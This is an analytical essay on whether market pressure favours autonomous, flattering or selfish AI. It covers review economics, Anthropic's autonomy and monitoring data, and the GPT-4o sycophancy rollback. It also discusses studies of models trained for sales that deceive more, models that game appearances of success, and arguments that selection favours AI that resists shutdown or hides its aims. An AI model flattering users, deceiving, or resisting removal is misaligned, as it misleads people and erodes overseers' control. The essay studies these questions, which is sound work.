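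Δp can be low even when the agent is unsafe, because it is roughly the chance that the agent makes a harmful error multiplied by the chance that a reviewer would catch it. With an error rate of 0.002 and a reviewer who catches half of the errors, Δp is 0.001. If the reviewer stops reading carefully and catches only one error in ten, Δp falls to 0.0002 and the firm has reason to save the $5, although the agent is as dangerous as before. Gwern expects reviews to get worse in this way, because people check a system less the more they trust it, and they lose the skill to check it. The firm could improve the reviews, but only if it knows why they rarely find anything.

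Firms can also check only some decisions. With Δp = 0.001 and s = 1, a $5 check pays for itself on any decision where an error would cost more than $5,000, so the firm can send those decisions to a person and let smaller ones through. If s falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to about $16,700. A firm that bears a lower share of the loss would therefore often raise the limit on what the agent may do alone, long before it stopped using human reviewers altogether.

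The share s also tends to fall as possible losses grow, because a firm can't pay out more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $2 million runs an agent that, without a check, has a one-in-a-million chance per decision of causing a $100 million loss. The expected harm is $100 per decision, but the company can lose at most $2 million, or 2% of the damage, so its own expected loss is only $2. It would skip a $5 check that prevents $100 of expected harm. Once the possible loss exceeds what the company could pay, a larger loss doesn't increase its incentive to be careful.

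The value of s can also be lower because victims may never learn which system harmed them, or because a contract may leave the loss with the customer. Compulsory insurance can raise it if insurers charge more for unchecked agents, and a firm with a reputation for mistakes loses sales on top of any damages it pays. A regulator could also take the decision away from the firm by requiring the check. These remedies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that markets can reward safety, but only when someone makes the firm bear the loss.

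Cheap automated review can also weaken the economic case for human review. Suppose a monitoring program costs five cents per decision and catches half of the errors that a person would catch. Even a firm that bears only 30% of the loss (s = 0.3) would avoid $1.50 in expected losses per decision, so the program would be worth buying. But even if the firm bore the whole loss, adding a person to check after the monitor would prevent only another $5 of expected harm, which is what the check costs. With a slightly better monitor, the human check would cost more than it saved. A guardrail such as the Scientist AI could therefore make agents safer while also leading firms to remove people from the approval process.

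### What people do with coding agents

A coding agent reads and edits a program's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it finishes or stops to ask a question. People have good reasons to give up step-by-step approval early in this kind of work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and they can usually undo a bad change before customers use it. L is therefore small for most steps, while approving hundreds of them would take up much of the day.

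Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides unusually detailed evidence from millions of interactions with the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The figures are self-reported, and Claude classified many of the interactions. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely let agents do more.

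Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. This fits Gwern's prediction that people will give up approval as it becomes a burden. But the difference may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who dislike trusting an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Even among the most experienced users, most sessions involved some manual approval.

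Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but interruptions don't all reflect vigilance. In Anthropic's breakdown, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

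The agent often stopped itself too. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This resembles the arrangement Drexler recommends, in which AI drafts the options and a person picks one. A profitable product already includes that pause, which counts against the idea that the market will remove every human decision. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, though the company can't tell from these data whether it asks at the right moments.

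The best-known figure in Anthropic's study is how long the agent works alone. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The long turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a rush of new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work.

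The growth to January was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. The company infers that capability wasn't the only cause, and that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Gwern's argument does not explain this gap well if it assumes that buyers adopt autonomy as soon as it saves time. Trust, habit and default settings seem to slow adoption. Still, Anthropic's own staff appear to be moving in the direction he predicted. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

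A broader sample covers nearly a million actions by software that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Claude judged that people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Someone concerned with safety might want more involvement on complex tasks, but these have more steps, so approving every step takes more work. The review rule predicts that people will stop approving each one.

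Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions had a person involved in some way, and that only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, some customers may have had people check the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

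The returns from delegating work to a coding agent may depend on the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each instruction led to about five actions by the agent when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. Novices achieved success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. People who know a subject can give the agent more to do and can tell when it has gone wrong, so their supervision is valuable even when they no longer approve each step.

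The June study excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. The February figures on approvals and run lengths also cover only interactive sessions. Both miss the uses in which people have given up the most control, so they probably understate how much autonomy some customers give their agents.

Anthropic concludes from its findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This seems reasonable for programming, because a firm that releases broken code usually suffers for it and can often find the fault by testing. The conclusion is weaker as general advice. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Outsiders may also bear most of the loss in those fields,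 so a low s could lead a firm to remove the reviewer before anyone had learned whether the agent was reliable.

Customers' use of agents also does not show that agents increase profits. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that more companies were scaling up their use of agents, but that the share reporting an effect on profits had not grown. Companies may be adopting agents because they expect returns, or because their competitors are adopting them. Gwern's argument requires only that companies expect autonomy to be profitable, but if returns stay small for years, the pressure he describes should weaken.

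### Task length and time unsupervised

Discussions of autonomy often cite time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR placed that model at the upper end of what its existing tasks can measure, so it would need longer tasks to measure how far above 16 hours the model's time horizon might be.

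Anthropic describes this result as the length of time the model could work, but the 16 hours are how long the task would take a person, and a model may finish it much faster. In its February study, Anthropic warned against comparing METR's figures directly with the length of turns in Claude Code, because METR tests models with no human interaction and no real consequences, while Claude Code's users interrupt and answer questions.

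Unsupervised work also requires a success rate far above 50%. If an agent fails at half of its tasks and a reviewer would catch every failure, Δp is 0.5, and a $5 check is worth paying for if a failure would cost the firm more than $10. Delegation becomes more attractive as models complete longer tasks, which is what time horizons measure. But a company that wants to remove its reviewer needs to know how reliably the agent does that company's work and how bad its failures are.

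*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the evidence on AI research. It points out that most of the available data come from capability tests, which may not reflect how much work companies have automated and don't show whether people's ability to oversee the research is keeping up. The paper proposes collecting direct measurements instead, including the share of research spending that goes on capital.

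### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing some direct measurements, including an index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work with no human in the loop. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work it measured at full autonomy.

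This is a very large change in six months, but Anthropic built the index itself from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no agreed standard method and that using AI to judge work by AI carries its own risks. A lenient rating would make the company look further ahead than it is. Outsiders have had few ways to check such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release.

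METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check in November, based on 11 weeks of examining data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It found that people remained in control of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

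METR formed its own conclusions, but it had to rely on Anthropic's data, and readers can't check much of its reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

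The report's productivity figure needs more caution. In METR's informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may be wrong, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But their answers are compatible with the much smaller gain in benchmark scores, because a twelvefold gain in people's own work need not bring a twelvefold gain in progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go only about 1.8 times faster.

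Human review is one step that has not kept pace with coding agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how review became the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company itself cites Amdahl's law, by which the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Anthropic could respond by hiring reviewers, slowing down, or handing more of the review to machines.

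Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that it has relied heavily on machines to oversee its agents. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' records afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 records for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two records per thousand, which implies that this system sent people about one record per one or two million.

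Human supervision extends beyond those 50 cases, because employees also direct their own agents and look at the results. But no company could pay people to approve a billion decisions a month, which would cost $5 billion at the invented price of $5 each. The cheap monitor makes this amount of agent activity affordable and has also become a main safeguard against the agents' errors. We can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

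People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer stop it, correct it or find out what it is doing. Longer unsupervised work does not by itself mean that this has happened. An agent that works alone for a day can remain under control if its permissions are narrow and someone can halt it. Ten seconds is long enough for an agent to do irreversible damage if it has access to the wrong account. Anthropic's figures show people approving fewer steps and delegating longer tasks, and METR found researchers still directing the work. These findings do not show that control has been lost, though agents elsewhere did exceed their authority in 2026, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face. Longer runs and a larger share of the work also do not show that an agent has a drive. In AI Prospects, Drexler describes AI that helps to build AI as an accelerating development process with no persistent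 self.

A research process can move faster than the people in charge of it can follow, even if it has no self. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above the threshold.

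Under the review rule, an AI developer has two unusual reasons to check less than society would want, even if its managers are worried about the outcome. It loses ground to rivals while people do the checking, and the worst possible losses are larger than any company could pay. An agreement among developers to slow down would weaken the first reason, because rivals would be waiting too. Dario Amodei called for this kind of pacing in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Anthropic expects its figures, including the share of research that Claude leads, to change if developers coordinate.

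## ChatGPT's flattering update: what does user demand reward?

Programmers can run the code an agent writes to see whether it works. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with their sister can't test the answer that way, and mostly judges it by how it reads. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, partly because trial users liked it, and had to withdraw it within days.

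The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

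### What OpenAI changed and why it shipped

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, with scores that combine signals about whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

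A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer totals 8 − 4w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. The honest answer wins as long as w is below 2/7, or about 0.29. Raising w from 0 to 0.15 looks harmless because the honest answer still leads 7.4 to 6.45. A second increase of the same size takes w to 0.30, and the flattering answer then leads 6.9 to 6.8. Training would now favour flattery, although neither increase would have caused this alone.

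OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. In a small trial that compared versions by users' ratings, preferences and usage, people seemed to like the new model. But some of the company's expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

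OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' impressions, and it released the update because trial users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". We can't tell how strongly people favoured the flattery itself, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the size of the trial users' preference and the update also changed other things that users might have liked.

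OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before the fuller account, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, calls the company's original explanation "paper thin". Long-term satisfaction can also mislead, because a user who never discovers that advice was bad can stay satisfied with it for years.

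### A correction within days

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

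This is good evidence for Krier's view that developers and societies can deal with failures as they appear. Customers disliked a product, and the company fixed it faster than any regulator could have acted. However, OpenAI mentioned complaints and usage data in its accounts, but not lost customers or revenue. The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining to a firm "voice" and ceasing to buy from it "exit". Here voice worked before customers had much time to leave. The company may well have acted because it feared exit, in which case market pressure still contributed to the fix.

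The fault was also unusually easy to spot. It appeared over two days in a product that 500 million people used each week. Users could compare the new version with the previous week's, and many of its answers were absurd enough to share as jokes. OpenAI still had the old model ready to restore. If ten updates had each made ChatGPT slightly more flattering, users would not have seen such a clear contrast. The restored version wasn't free of the problem either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points to reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions before the April update, though its author did not know how often this happened.

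### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users still objected to losing GPT-4o. Some had built their writing or work habits around it, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It soon made GPT-5 warmer as well, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

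OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite new protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. But only subscribers could choose it by then, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering April update, so the protesters weren't asking for that version. They may have valued GPT-4o's style, familiarity or warmth, and preferring a warm manner isn't a mistake. But the model that OpenAI restored to paying customers in August had done worse on the company's own test of flattery. In February, OpenAI withdrew the model over the objections of its remaining users, while facing lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for suicides. Legal risk and the cost of running an old model may have mattered more to that decision than demand did.

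### How often do ordinary models take the user's side?

We can't tell from one bad update how much models flatter people the rest of the time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. Four of the models were proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and anyone can download the other seven. *Science* published a longer version in March 2026, with a third experiment added (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

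Cheng and colleagues gave the models more than 11,000 descriptions of personal situations and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They divided the number of endorsements by the number of replies that took a clear position. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed 47% of actions from a set chosen as potentially harmful, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. These rates leave out neutral replies, and the median model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements in the potentially harmful set. The researchers found the same general pattern when they counted neutral and implicit replies in other ways.

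The study's best-known figure comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. By itself, this figure could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery, because a coin toss would also clear about half of the posters. Testing the models on posts where the community had cleared the poster would help to separate the two.

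The experiments give more direct evidence about what users reward. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified for some participants and as unjustified for others. Compared with the second group, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

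In the experiment added for the *Science* version, 801 people read a reply to an imagined dilemma. Some were told that an AI had written it, and others that a person had. Readers trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery shifted their views as much as flattery attributed to a person. Labeling advice as AI-written may therefore do little to protect readers.

These results support the worry that users prefer a product that serves them badly, but they have two important limits. First, after a single conversation, participants stated what they would do, and the researchers did not observe whether they came back or would have paid. Second, the alternative model treated the participants' behaviour as morally unacceptable, and the study had no neutral version, so some people may have given the flattering model higher marks because they disliked being scolded. A company could sell a tactful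 adviser that explained the other person's side, which might compete with flattery much better.

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that predates the update OpenAI withdrew. Users had therefore been receiving some flattery for months without comparable protest. Developers have since largely replaced the models behind the 49% figure, so it may be too high or too low for the products of late 2026.

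### Training models to win customers

People's ratings are only one way for commercial pressure to enter training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on success with an audience. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay about competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value. The researchers gave two fairly small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, three jobs: selling electronics, writing campaign messages for political candidates and posting about news stories.

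In the sales task, the seller model wrote two pitches from the same Amazon product description. Another model then simulated 20 customers with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and chose the pitch they preferred. One training method made the seller more likely to produce the pitch most customers chose, and a second also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts on both pitches. The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on products not used in training, and used another model to check for false claims. Throughout, they prompted the sellers to stay truthful.

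The trained models usually won more often, and in most cases they also misled people more. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. The table gives matched results for training on the customers' thoughts. A gain of five points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the original model.

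| Model and task | Gain over an even split | What rose or fell | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

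The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14% rise means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. That could still matter to a shop that sends out a million pitches, but it doesn't show a model that lies whenever lying would help it make a sale. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss.

The link between winning and deceiving is also less consistent than the title suggests. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented more products with almost no increase in sales. When El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe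 behaviour on social media fell slightly.

Real people also chose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which closely matches the result with simulated customers. This suggests that simulated customers can predict what persuades real ones, at least for short descriptions of electronics.

But neither audience had to use what it bought. In one of the study's examples, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product information never mentioned the material. A real buyer who found hard plastic instead could return the case and leave a bad review, and a regulator could fine the seller, but the simulation included none of these consequences. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise false claims and so reduce the effect. The study shows what training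 on first impressions can produce, but not how much of the effect would remain after a year of real sales.

### What buyers can judge, and when

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities people can inspect before they buy, such as a coat's colour, from those they learn about by using the product, such as how well the coat wears. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added qualities that buyers may be unable to judge even after use. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

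AI systems have qualities of all three sorts. A user can see at once whether an answer is fluent, polite and quick. A shop that audits its accounts can find out within months whether its refund agent pays the wrong people. But someone who takes ChatGPT's advice not to apologise to their sister may never find out whether an apology would have ended the quarrel. Bad advice also hurts the sister, even though she isn't the customer.

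Market selection works well for the first group of qualities and reasonably well for the second, if customers stay long enough to learn and can switch to a competitor. For the third, it may favor whatever makes a product look good. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. They apparently wanted impartial advice and believed they had received it, so they had no reason to look for a better adviser.

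Users usually give a thumbs-up before the advice has had any consequences. Training on these ratings therefore strengthens qualities that users notice immediately, whether or not they would still approve a month later. A company could catch advice that soon goes wrong by waiting longer to measure satisfaction. To detect harm that users never trace back to the advice, it needs evidence from someone other than the user. OpenAI had a little of that evidence in April 2025, from the testers who thought the model's behavior was off.

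Buyers also can't judge whether an agent will obey in situations that nobody has tested. Other markets handle hidden qualities with licences, guarantees and independent inspection, and AI could have these too. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI responds in the same article that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

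In AI Prospects, Drexler warns about systems selected to please people. He suggests that this danger may be more insidious than that of a rogue machine, because the harm comes from success on a measure that people chose. The April update fits this description fairly well, since training raised users' approval as intended. It fits less well in that users soon recognised the result as a fault. Drexler's worry is more convincing for milder flattery that people continue to enjoy.

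In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that people may select AI for its power to hold attention and so cause social harm. He compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, and he holds the companies responsible and sees no selfish aim in the product. That seems right about GPT-4o, since the scores it received in training are enough to explain its flattery. If so, an AI system can remain a tool, with no drives at all, while market demand makes it worse for its users.

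### Has competition improved alignment?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues by contrast that the hurry to release better models has given developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. He was answering a common fear that this hurry would lead them to skimp on testing. As in Krier's argument, the commercial logic is that customers want systems that do what they ask. Boudry adds that newer models have scored better on alignment tests and calls this "domestication working as advertised".

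The aftermath of the April update offers some support. OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests after customers complained, and by its own measure the next major model flattered people less than half as often. Developers are also getting better tools. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. For deception, the agents improved safety scores without making the model less capable, and their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This shows that companies can make progress on alignment cheaply, but not that competition caused the progress, because a company worried about safety might have paid for the same research even without rivals.

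Better scores also depend on what the tests can detect. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes models that try to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He attributes most of this behaviour to a jumble of motives that performed well in training, and doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage or the result of a coherent hidden goal. He calls this account speculative. If it is right, some of the improvement that buyers and testers see could come from models getting better at looking successful, which would earn them approval from anyone who can't check the work.

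OpenAI's election rules are a more concrete example of a safeguard and its limits. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on campaign material through the company's paid service, it rejected the material. They found no comparable barrier to training models to make sales or win attention on social media. OpenAI had restricted a use that could bring it political trouble but not the uses that ordinary businesses would pay for.

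Developers seem unsure that competition will do enough. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI companies were asking for outside help to slow the race. Firms that expected the race to make their products safe would be unlikely to ask for that, though Rinehart could reply that companies may also want relief from competition for commercial reasons. A fairer test of his argument would give successive models from rival companies the same questions about personal conflicts and have people who know both sides of each conflict judge the advice. If flattery fell steadily in that test, and not only in the developers' own, competition would have improved a quality that most users can't judge for themselves.

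## Domesticated animals: does selection among AI systems breed docility or selfishness?

When Boudry says that better alignment scores show domestication at work, he treats AI companies as breeders, who choose which animals to keep and breed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks these breeders have far less choice than it seems. He argues that competition between companies already makes AI development a case of natural selection, and that the systems it favours will tend to be selfish.

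### Lewontin's conditions and the case for selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that has:

1. variation: its members differ from one another;
2. heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from;
3. differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

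Nothing on the list is specific to genes or living things. AI systems vary, because companies sell many of them and customers adapt them further. Developers base new versions on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Customers buy some systems much more than others, and rivals imitate the best sellers. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same technology as Chrome.

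Hendrycks's argument that selection leads to selfishness depends on which traits help an AI system spread. He lists being useful, but also appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence. He also expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because the first agent has more options.

A trait can spread among AI systems without anyone wanting it. Suppose half of all shops use refund agent A, which they can cancel in an afternoon, and half use agent B, which takes months to remove because it connects to the accounts, the stockroom and the payroll. Nobody designed B to be hard to remove, and no shop likes it better. Each year 80% of A's customers renew and 90% of B's do, and new shops copy what existing shops use. The ratio of B's customers to A's then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each year, so after ten years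 B has about 76% of the market.

Hendrycks would call B selfish, but he uses the word unusually, to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intention. By that definition, an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed, or when it helps people build AI that is harder to inspect. His appendix adds that selfishness in this sense does not entail self-preservation, seeking power or colluding with other systems. Evidence that competition spreads labour-saving software therefore supports his claim about selfishness as he defines it. It does little to show that AI systems will deceive people or resist being switched off, which are the traits that would make the conclusion frightening.

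Hendrycks anticipates the objection that people do the selecting, and answers that people who must stay competitive have little freedom in what they select. If one company breeds selfish traits out of its agents and loses performance, another will sell agents that still have them. By the time customers notice the problem, they may also depend on a system too heavily to remove it. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and describes nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

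### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them by whether they undergo natural selection. The dimensions include how accurately members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how much a member's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Animals that pass on many small genetic differences are a textbook case of natural selection, while an empire that grows without producing offspring and a computer virus that makes only exact copies of itself are marginal cases.

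Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs greatly from textbook cases of evolution. Engineers design many of the changes and can replace an entire architecture in one step. Useful ideas also spread between companies, as they did from Chrome to Edge, whereas most animals inherit their traits only from their parents. Most important, in their view, people choose which systems to keep, and they do so with some foresight. Even random changes can produce systems that people want if people select among the results.

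They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. AI development meets the minimal conditions for it, but his prediction of selfishness draws on what *blind* selection has produced in the wild. Dogs also meet the minimal conditions, since they vary, pass on their temperaments, and differ in how many puppies they leave. But people often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

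This objection succeeds against any direct inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it is less effective against Hendrycks's point about constrained choice. A shepherd lost very little by getting rid of a vicious puppy, while a company that withdraws its best-selling agent may lose the market. The shops in the refund example all choose deliberately, but the agent that is hard to remove still spreads.

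Boudry and Friederich answer with industries in which competition did not erode safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. They credit regulation, liability and consumers' preferences, so these cases support well-regulated competition. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor and that engineers understand its workings less well. Breeders had a similarly poor understanding of what they bred and were sometimes surprised, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich take this as a reason to expect accidents, but not selection for dominance.

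They also distinguish "domesticated" from "safe". An army that controlled every step of its AI systems' reproduction could breed them for lethality, just as some people have bred dogs to fight, and those systems would be dangerous even though they were domesticated.

They also consider an AI system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfish aims to survive the process. They reply that such a system would already need selfish aims, which the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. That is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's argument, though it leaves open whether ordinary training could produce such aims in some other way.

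Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They expect that AI systems would evolve drives for survival and dominance, and resistance to being switched off, if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They call this *going feral*. An AI that redesigned itself according to its own plan would be a different case, because its foresight would replace blind selection, but that is little reassurance to people if the plan isn't theirs.

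### Foxes bred for tameness

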